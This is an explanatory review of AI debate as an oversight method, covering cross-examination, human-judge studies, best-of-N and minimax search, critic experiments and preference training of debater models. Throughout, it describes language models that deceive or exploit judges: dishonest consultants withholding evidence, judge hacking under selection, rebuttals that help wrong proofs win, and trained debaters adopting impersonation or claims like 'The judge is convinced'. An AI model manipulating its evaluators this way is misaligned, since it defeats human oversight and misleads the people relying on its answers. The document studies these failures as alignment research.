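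The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the explanation took up space and judges found it hard to follow. Judges couldn't simply punish vagueness either, because nobody can define every term in 250 characters and honest debaters were vague too.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to solve this problem. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the rules save a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
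2. Later, the opponent can put a question of up to 200 characters to the copy. The copy has seen nothing that happened after the claim, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack.
3. The opponent can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, of copies that can't communicate with each other.
4. The opponent chooses which answer to show the judge. The rest of the questioning stays out of the transcript, so it takes up none of the judge's time.

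In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The current version of the dishonest debater would pick whichever meaning was safer, but the copy has to answer without knowing which is safer.

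Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater. If ten copies each chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin, they would all agree once in 512 times on average. Otherwise, the honest debater would have two contradictory answers to show the judge. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle on one meaning when it makes the claim, as if it had written out all its definitions in advance.

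In theory, cross-examination also lets debate handle harder problems. Debaters with unlimited computing power could convince a judge of correct answers to problems in NEXP, a class believed to be larger than PSPACE, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. The judge could never read such a solution, but cross-examination effectively commits a debater to all of it.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers approximated the rule. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original claim, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. The researchers also proposed playing in pairs, with one partner leaving the room and later answering the same question without having seen the rest of the debate. The opposing pair would win if it could tell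 which answer came from the absent partner. The researchers had not tested this version, and a commenter on the post pointed out that a pair expecting to lose could demand a challenge and guess, which would give it an even chance of winning.

Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but the researchers suspected that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. The copy being questioned might say, for example, that a question was badly framed. They hoped the honest debater could show the judge this answer to stop the other side from relying on the claim later. They also worried that debaters might use the questioning to create confusion and force a draw. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem, and Li and colleagues were still designing a protocol against them in 2026.

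Training models under this rule might also be difficult because each debater would need to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and in self-play all of these are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

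Language models should otherwise suit cross-examination well, since a developer can save a model's state at any point, but published experiments that train or test models under this rule are hard to find. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a theoretical game called "debate with cross-examination". In that game, the cross-examiner receives the other side's probability estimates for each step of a computation and can stop the game to dispute one, but it doesn't question earlier copies of its opponent.

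### Arguments that didn't help readers

The OpenAI team was looking for failures it could fix and did not try to measure small differences in accuracy. Researchers at New York University tried to measure such differences using multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. Writers earned a 50-cent bonus when a judge chose their incorrect answer and a 10-cent bonus when a judge chose their correct one, because lying convincingly is harder.

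The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, so they could search the story, which was about 5,000 words long, but had no time to read it. They did best when they saw the story and quotations but no arguments. Across three groups of questions, accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations added, and 68–72% with both quotations and arguments added.

Judges were more likely to choose an answer when the argument for it was longer or had more quotations, whether or not the argument was true. Ten extra words raised the likelihood by about 1.2 percentage points, and an extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for incorrect ones, so favouring length did not help judges find the correct answer. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

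*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether arguments help judges more when they are answered. The researchers kept only the better half of a pilot group, 16 people, as judges. They gave them five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. Without arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. After reading both rounds, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The arguments also made little difference when the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. None of these effects was statistically significant.

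When one answer was clearly right, the writers defending it mostly pointed to facts in the story. Writers defending the wrong answer used a wider range of tactics, including lying and taking facts out of context. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers might be partly right.

### Debate against assigned consultancy

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. Both debaters made opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could question the debaters and gave a probability for each answer after every round. Judges lost a small part of their score for each extra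 round, which gave them a reason to stop once they were fairly sure.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%.

The comparison had some flaws. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June, and by then some of the participants had changed. The result was still significant, though only just, after they adjusted for differences between judges.

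These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who could search the story alone, and found that the arguments added nothing. Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one, for judges who depended entirely on what the advocates told them. Michael and colleagues also suggest that debate worked better in their study because judges could ask questions and debaters never knew which round would be the last. But extra rounds don't always matter. In 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference when weak models judged arguments about code and logic, and that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

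Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, mostly by withholding evidence. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a consultant who was asked for evidence on the other side could say there was none, but that seeming cooperative could also be useful.

In one of the researchers' examples, the judge has to say why a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants scapegoats. In the debate, the honest side quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer after three rounds. In the consultancy, the consultant argued that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge asked what a debater on the other side would say, and the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. After 11 turns, the judge chose the wrong answer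 with 60% confidence.

A persistent judge could sometimes get the truth out of a consultant. One consultancy was about the main benefit of having one's body altered for life on another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, using short, selective quotations. The judge kept asking for the text between the quotations until the consultant supplied it, and it showed that hardly anyone wanted the procedure. The judge then became 90% confident in the correct answer, efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Michael and colleagues say such successes were not typical.

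### Why judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong and recorded the reasons, often more than one per case. The percentages below come from only about two dozen such debates and about two dozen such consultancies.

| Reason | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
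| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
| Honest side lied and was caught | 8% | 4% |

In another 8% of the failed debates, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues think requiring an extra round would easily fix both kinds of early stopping.

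Perhaps most surprisingly, debaters defending the correct answer sometimes lied. In one debate, the correct answer was that a woman called Evelyn had fooled an officer into trusting her. Its defender falsely said that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father. The opponent used quotations to show that only Evelyn and the officer were on the balcony at the time, and the judge became 99% confident in the wrong answer. The researchers had not told judges to punish lies, but judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious one. This habit discourages lying, but here it led the judge to reject the correct answer because its defender had lied.

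Michael and colleagues argue that better debaters would make debate more accurate, because honest debaters would miss less evidence. They expect the opposite in consultancy, where better consultants would hide more. As support, they note that judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took the debaters' place. Accuracy was therefore higher with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate and lower in consultancy, but neither difference was statistically significant.

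### How far the evidence extends to trained models

These experiments show which tactics clever people think of, but training can produce tactics that nobody thought of. The participants in the 2023 study held 154 debates over about seven months, whereas reinforcement learning can update a model thousands of times. If vague claims win slightly more often than precise ones, those updates can make the model vaguer.

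Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. In one debate, the dishonest side used its last turn to ask the judge for a vote "because it would make me happy", with emojis. The OpenAI debaters tried harder to break the rules, but they were a small group and relied on each other's good faith whenever they went back to fix a definition.

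The New York University results are also limited because, as Michael noted in 2024, the human study covered only one domain. In that study, a verified quotation from the story could often settle the matter. The physics debaters had no such evidence, and their advantage was that they understood concepts the judge found confusing. The physics debates were closer to the situation debate is meant for, and in them the OpenAI team encountered obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories.

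## Arguments found by search instead of training

Human debaters can overlook a winning argument. A program can search for one without any model being trained. In a very small game, it can try every possible move, so it won't miss a winning one. In a larger game, it can at least generate many arguments and keep the one the judge likes best.

### A debate about pixels

The 2018 debate proposal included a game based on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge. One names the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one lit pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can pick misleading ones. The judge is a small neural network trained on random pixels, and it decides which digit fits better.

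Given six random lit pixels and no debate, this judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, but was credited with a win if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked. Without the commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

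The search also showed that liars could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because the rules let debaters reveal only lit pixels. An 8 has a stroke that a 5 lacks, and the honest debater could not show the judge the empty space where that stroke would be.

In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the game to compare debate with consultancy. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles. They used each collection both in its original form and with the simplest statistical differences between classes removed, for six datasets in total. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, few enough for a program to score them all.

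The consultant names a class and shows the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, an opponent picks half the cells and tries to lower that confidence. A program finds both sides' best moves by exact minimax, working backward through the whole game tree.

The researchers could also weaken the agents by having them pick at random from their k best options. With k = 1, an agent always plays its best move. The weakest agent, with the largest k, shows random cells but still names the class that the judge scores highest on average over all 58,905 views. On the original digits, this class was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a judge who saw one random view.

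Against a frozen judge, stronger consultants gave less accurate answers. Proposer accuracy was lower with the strongest consultant than with the weakest on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. On the altered digits, it fell from 94.7% to 72.0% because the strongest consultant could find rare sets of four cells that made a wrong digit look right. In debate, accuracy on the altered digits stayed at about 93%. Across the six datasets, the strongest debaters ranged from 4.0 points less accurate than the weakest agent to 1.8 points more accurate.

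As the consultant became stronger, judge accuracy usually rose at first because the consultant chose clearer evidence. On five of the six datasets, accuracy then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's errors. A less thorough search that tested only moderately strong consultants could have missed this decline and led a researcher to conclude that persuasion was helping.

The opponent prevented harm but added little. With equally strong debaters, debate never beat the judge's average opinion by more than 2.9 points. On the altered clothing images, four well-chosen cells would have let the judge be right 96.8% of the time, but the strongest debaters were right only 73–74% of the time. The researchers think the opponent mainly kept the proposer away from the rare views that fool the judge. This works well with pictures because random cells usually favour the right class, whereas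 random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about its plot.

A frozen judge of this kind was trained on random cells, so the researchers also trained judges on the cells that the agents chose, using the correct labels. These judges were also given the class that each agent claimed. On the original digits, consultants were right 94.4% of the time, and proposers in two-turn debates were right 93.4% to 94.1% of the time. On the altered clothing images, the figures were 75.5% for consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% for debate. Four-turn debates did worse, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

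The trained judges mostly believed the claim but penalised lies they could detect, which kept the consultant fairly honest. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore seems to have depended on a judge who was easy to fool. The researchers recommend training the judge in future experiments, because the theory assumes a judge whose only limitation is computing power. But a developer without correct labels can't do this, so their situation would be closer to the frozen-judge experiment, where debate had an advantage.

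Because pixels provide evidence but no arguments, the researchers added a minimal kind of argument by letting the agents attach a signal of 0 or 1 to each cell they revealed. The signals had no meaning at first, so the agents and the judge had to develop a code. The proposer used it mostly to repeat the class it had already announced, and accuracy barely changed.

### When both debaters name the same answer

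The original debate proposal lets both debaters defend the same answer, and the 2026 game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the proposer's payoff is the judge's confidence in its answer minus the judge's confidence in the opponent's answer. The proposer says that the digit is a 3. The judge would end up 70% confident in 3 and 20% confident in 8, the best alternative. An opponent who names 8 loses by 0.5. An opponent who also names 3 gets a draw:

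0.7 − 0.7 = 0

The opponent therefore names 3. The payoff is then zero whichever cells the judge sees, so neither side has any reason to show useful cells.

The table shows results for two-turn games on the original digits. The researchers trained these judges too, but the judges saw only the cells, not the debaters' claims.

| What the opponent does | Proposer accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
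| No opponent (consultancy) | – | 95.8% |
| Attacks the proposer's answer without naming one | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Names an answer before seeing the evidence | 93.8% | 58.4% |
| Names an answer after seeing all the evidence | 88.1% | 87.8% |

When the opponent named its answer first, the judge did slightly worse than a judge shown random cells. The proposer was still right 93.8% of the time, because a wrong answer would have let the opponent win by naming a better one. The two sides usually agreed on the right digit, but the judge saw little evidence for it. Training on such debates would reward good answers without teaching either side to give evidence for them.

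The researchers solve this by making the opponent name its answer last. Once all four cells are visible, the opponent names whichever class the judge considers most likely. The proposer scores zero if that class is its own and loses otherwise. Suppose the opponent's cells lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer, 3, to 40% and raise its confidence in 8 to 45%. The opponent names 8, and the proposer loses by 0.05. The proposer therefore has to show evidence that keeps 3 ahead, while the opponent has to look for evidence that puts another digit ahead.

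The commit-last rule raised judge accuracy to 87.8%, but accuracy was even higher when the opponent never named an answer. The researchers still prefer commit-last, because an opponent with nothing to defend can criticise at little risk, which may make the judge too doubtful of correct answers. In games where the judge could see the claims, accuracy was 93–94% under all three rules, so the collapse in accuracy affects judges who have to work from the evidence alone. The researchers suggest testing the commit-last rule in more realistic debates.

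### How best-of-N selects arguments

A language model can write far too many different arguments for a program to try them all. Best-of-N sampling looks only at a sample of them. Suppose a researcher has a pool of N outputs, ranked from 1 (the judge's lowest score) to N (its highest). A program draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The probability that it keeps the output with rank r is

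(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. The formula lets researchers generate one pool and calculate the effect of any amount of selection without sampling again.

For example, suppose a model writes five solutions to a problem, three of which are correct. The judge overrates one wrong solution, ranking it first, and ranks the other wrong one last. The program draws solutions at random, with replacement, and picks the one the judge ranks highest. With one draw, it picks a correct solution 60% of the time. With three draws, it picks the overrated solution 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time and a correct one 50% of the time. With ten draws, it picks the overrated solution 89% of the time and a correct one 11%. More draws raise the proposer's win rate while lowering its accuracy, which is judge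 hacking.

Now suppose a critique moves the overrated solution down to second-lowest, below all three correct ones. With ten draws, the judge then picks a correct solution 99.99% of the time. Whether selection helps depends on which solutions the judge ranks highest, so a critic is useful if it improves that ranking.

### The 2024 experiments

Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was both their strongest debater and their main judge. The judge was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after assigned consultancies, and 76% after debates. A judge who could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

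They also ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made by applying different amounts of selection and revision to four models. All were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that won more, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive, because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' original training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers, so selection had more room to find better deceptive arguments.

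The more successful debaters used more and longer quotations that the program could verify, and made up fewer. These tactics should help judges find the truth, but the judges also rewarded worse ones. Debaters told to write 300 words won more often than those told to write 100, so Khan and colleagues rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words. The judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. The encouraging results therefore come from a set-up in which the researchers had already limited some ways to exploit the judges.

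Khan and colleagues also tried showing the judge only the debaters' quotations. The judge was more accurate this way than when shown the arguments too, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges in 2022.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions that the judge could read in full. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most judges were weaker models. Debate beat assigned consultancy, but on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

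Best-of-4 made the debaters more persuasive without clearly improving judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, which best-of-N is supposed to approximate. However, they had the debater model choose the most persuasive of its own four arguments. Khan and colleagues usually used the judge's model to choose among 16, so their selection was stronger and closer to what the judge would reward.

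Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when a model picks its own answer, using existing debates in which the model's assigned answer was the one it would have given anyway. The model was right on 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In open consultancy, wrong answers convinced judges about as easily as correct ones. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

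### Searching over solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Both 2024 studies selected arguments for answers that already existed and measured judge accuracy. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment had the proposer write its own solutions, searched over whole exchanges, and measured proposer accuracy. The search works as follows:

1. A model writes 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 outputs per question and costs about $500.
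2. For each exchange, the judge gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each critique, the best-of-N formula favours the rebuttals that raise this probability most.
4. For each solution, the formula with its ranking reversed favours the critiques that lower the probability most. The expected result becomes the solution's score.
5. The formula then selects among the solutions using these scores.

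Unlike in self-play training, the researchers can vary the amount of selection separately for solutions, critiques and rebuttals. They can also leave out just the rebuttals, or both the rebuttals and the critiques.

In the main experiment, the debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller model that had to answer yes or no immediately. The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof. The researchers chose questions that the proposer usually got wrong.

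Without a critic, increasing selection led to judge hacking on the programming problems, where the proposer won more often but its solutions were correct less often. On the grid puzzles, selection raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so even a weak judge could be a useful guide there. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy.

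However, an ordinary critique worked about as well as the best of ten, and the same was true of rebuttals. A follow-up analysis compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which makes the solution's score more reliable, helped a lot. Using only the critique that lowered the score most had little effect, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

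This is a problem for the usual argument for debate, which relies on competition to produce better critics. In these tests, most of the benefit came from having a critic at all and from averaging over several critiques. But Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the question settled. Heavy selection leaves few critiques that count, so the results are noisy and could hide a small benefit from stronger critics. Stronger critics might also matter only on harder questions, or once the proposer has learned to get past ordinary critics.

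One transcript shows how a critique can win. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) after checking it against a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried some small cases, found that the formula seemed to fit, and insisted that it must be wrong anyway. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic said that for two arms of length one the answer is 4, while the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to 0%.

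Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the critique's number is also wrong. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other end then takes three more steps on average, so the correct answer is 5. The formula does fail in this case, but the critique persuaded the judge with a miscalculation, which training would have rewarded.

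Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, and the researchers think this was because stronger critiques more often contained counterexamples. On another problem, more selection made the proposer less accurate. Even the strongest critique of that program contained no counterexample. It listed suspected faults and then worked through examples that the program handled correctly.

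Some critics also damaged their own credibility. The researchers had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often named a fault before checking whether it was real. A critic might withdraw several objections before finding a genuine error, and by then the judge had become suspicious.

Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On the Lean proofs, they lowered the proposer's accuracy but raised its win rate, so they helped wrong proofs win. The proposer was instructed never to concede, so it had to defend broken proofs as firmly as valid ones. The judge could not run the proof checker, and it is probably hard to reject a confident explanation of why a step works just by reading it.

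Debate also makes the transcript longer, so the researchers tested whether the proposer would have done as well with more room to think before answering. Debate did better than extra thinking on programming problems and grid puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

### When a critic helps the judge

Best-of-N with a critic works only if the critic improves the judge's scores. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that the critic did this only when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

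They compared debate with open consultancy for five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without selecting among arguments. They measured judges by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and wrong answers. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Debate's gain in macro-F1 |
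|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 99% | 98% | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | +0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 82% | 31% | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 67% | 53% | −0.002 |

For the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The benefit depended partly on the instructions, since the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell from 0.140 to 0.073 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

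For the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked less often when there was a critic. Because both conditions failed together, five pairs are too few to show which one matters more. Being better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't seem to be enough, since every debater had this advantage, including the two whose critiques didn't help.

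*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers, added mathematics, for a total of eight combinations of models and tasks. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it saw the solution without further argument. Debate's advantage there came only from avoiding the harm done by a consultant that argued for its own answer.

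The update also suggests that judges often follow the critic even when they seem to be checking, which is safe only while the critic is usually right. On the programming problems, the judge in the largest Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap may exist because critics make more mistakes on harder questions.

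Julian Michael objected that this set-up is closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate, because the critic can agree with the proposer. He also worried that macro-F1 could favour debate. The researchers replied that debate's ordinary accuracy was also higher, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, in the five successful combinations. They agreed that their debates were not adversarial and plan to train models under both kinds of rules.

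The critic's freedom to agree might also explain why rebuttals made no difference here but helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's tasks. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack every solution, even correct ones, so the proposer could use its rebuttal to answer a false accusation. The judge's ability may matter too, since in their 2026 training experiment Kenton and colleagues found that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker.

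### What search can't find

Best-of-N will usually miss tactics that a model rarely uses. If a tactic appears once in 1,000 outputs, a sample of 16 will include it 1.6% of the time and a sample of 50 about 4.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning can build on a rare success until the tactic becomes routine, though it faces the exploration problem that Buhl and colleagues describe.

Arcadia Alignment argues that search can still show which direction training will go. Earlier research on single models found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning produce similar relationships between win rate and accuracy, although reinforcement learning goes further. If accuracy is already falling after ten samples, training will probably make it fall more. The researchers are less sure that this holds when two players compete. They regard good results under search as necessary but not sufficient for good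 results in training.

The models in these experiments had also received training that encourages honesty. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. These concessions make the dishonest side look weaker than it might be after debate training, since rewarding a model for winning over thousands of debates could teach it to stop conceding.

Search also treats each question separately, so finding a misleading argument about one program doesn't affect the arguments about the next. In training, a model can learn to use a phrase on every question if it makes the judge slightly more favourable each time. Arcadia Alignment says its method cannot be used to study such habits. Kenton and colleagues' proposer learned some in training, including impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

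## Training debaters and consultants on assigned answers

The first two experiments that trained language models to write debate arguments appeared in 2023 and 2024. In both, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so training could change only how it argued. Later experiments, including one by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, let the model choose its answer.

An important forerunner, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), had models select evidence rather than write arguments. An agent received a school reading passage, a question about it and an answer to support. The agent picked one sentence from the passage, and a judge model had to answer the question from that sentence alone. The researchers trained agents to predict which sentence would move the judge furthest toward the assigned answer, which doesn't require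 knowing the correct answer.

When people were then shown the sentences and four possible answers, they chose the best trained agent's answer 42% of the time, about as often as when other people had picked the sentence. The figure was only 38% for an agent that tried every sentence on the same judge and kept the most effective one, possibly because it found sentences that exploited the judge's quirks. The trained agent's sentences raised the share of people choosing its answer from 53% to 75% when the answer was right, but also from 16% to 31% when it was wrong.

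### Training the judge together with the debaters

Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2, its 2023 model, on questions from the collection that the New York University researchers had used with human debaters. It used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others for testing. The debaters could read the passage each question was about, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and one argument for each answer.

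Earlier models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single opening argument and tried to anticipate the most obvious objections. The debaters no longer replied to each other, but they still competed for the judge's vote.

At first, Anthropic trained only the debaters. They learned to begin every defence of a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might seem correct at first glance but that a closer look favoured their own. This opening helped persuade the judge. It stopped being a problem once Anthropic also trained the judge, using the correct answers, presumably because the judge could then learn that the opening tends to come with wrong answers.

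Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the main judge had not just become better at guessing. Each accuracy figure is an average over debaters of many strengths, so the rise shows that the judge got better at reading arguments. It does not show that the arguments became more useful, and for any one version of the judge, debater strength did not strongly affect accuracy.

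Bowman (2023) reported in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the debaters became more persuasive, gaining about 100 Elo points, and that the judge's accuracy rose even though dishonest debaters also became more effective. The judge was much more likely to be wrong when the dishonest side was stronger than when the honest side was. Training the judge reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

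The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. Anthropic hadn't limited it, but would have added a penalty if the debaters had started copying whole passages. A researcher who read about 30 debates thought the debaters were learning to find better evidence and better ways to argue for whichever answer they were assigned.

One of the published debates shows how the quotation checker could undermine a correct argument. A character called Dan takes a companion to a prison, but one debater wrongly argues that they went to a time machine factory and claims that the passage contains no details suggesting a prison. The honest debater quotes a scene in which their vehicle passes through a barred door at a place "where they do time", but the checker labels this quotation as unverified, probably because of a small copying error. The judge had instructions to trust only verified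 quotations, so it might have dismissed the best evidence for the correct answer.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether training the debaters makes a fixed judge more accurate, which Anthropic's results had left open. Their debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Each debate was over a question about a short story that the judge couldn't read, with one side defending the correct answer and the other the most plausible wrong one. Each side gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in which it could reply.

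Llama-3-8B was a poor debater at first. In the published examples, it addresses the judge as "Ladies and gentlemen" and quotes nothing from the story. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, about a fifth from people and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters therefore learned to quote the story by imitating speeches, before training rewarded them for winning. The researchers trained the consultant on a similar set of consultancy speeches.

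The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on verdicts by human judges, about 10% of which were wrong. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. Michael, a co-author, said that the judge used by Khan and colleagues had believed consultants about 90% of the time. An overly trusting judge makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and brought its confidence closer to how often it was right, and the researchers then froze it.

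To train the debaters, they needed pairs of speeches to compare. They produced these with a method called branching rollouts:

1. One debater is the target. It writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one.
2. The researchers combine the opponent's speech with each of the target's openings, which gives two versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one, which gives four complete debates.
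4. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer.

Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.9 and 0.5 in the two debates that follow the target's first opening, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the two that follow the other opening. Each second speech's score is the confidence in its own debate. Each opening's score is the average over the two debates that follow it, so the openings score 0.7 and 0.5. An opening that looks strong but leaves the target in a weak position will therefore score badly.

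This gives three pairs to compare, one of openings and one of second speeches in each version. The researchers ran the procedure once for each side of 1,252 questions, producing 7,512 pairs. They then repeated this with debaters trained on the first set, and trained the final model on both sets.

### The modified preference loss

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For each pair of speeches, y₀ and y₁, the method calculates two probabilities:

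P = σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁))

Pθ = σ(β[log(πθ(y₀|x) / πref(y₀|x)) − log(πθ(y₁|x) / πref(y₁|x))])

P is the target preference for y₀. r(y) is a speech's score from the branching rollouts, and γ (7 for debate and 10 for consultancy) sets how strongly a difference in scores affects P. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

Pθ is how strongly the model currently prefers y₀. The prompt x contains the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches the debater can see. πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y given x, and πref(y|x) is the same probability for the model before preference training. The constant β, set at 0.5, controls how far the model has to move from its starting point to express a given preference.

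The loss is then:

loss = H(P, Pθ) + α × L(yw)

H is cross-entropy, which is smallest when Pθ equals P. L(yw) is the ordinary imitation loss on yw, the higher-scoring speech, and α is its weight, 0.005. This term raises the probability of the better speech itself, not just its probability relative to the alternative. The paper prints the term as απθ(yw), which would lower that probability if read literally, but the purpose is clear from the accompanying text.

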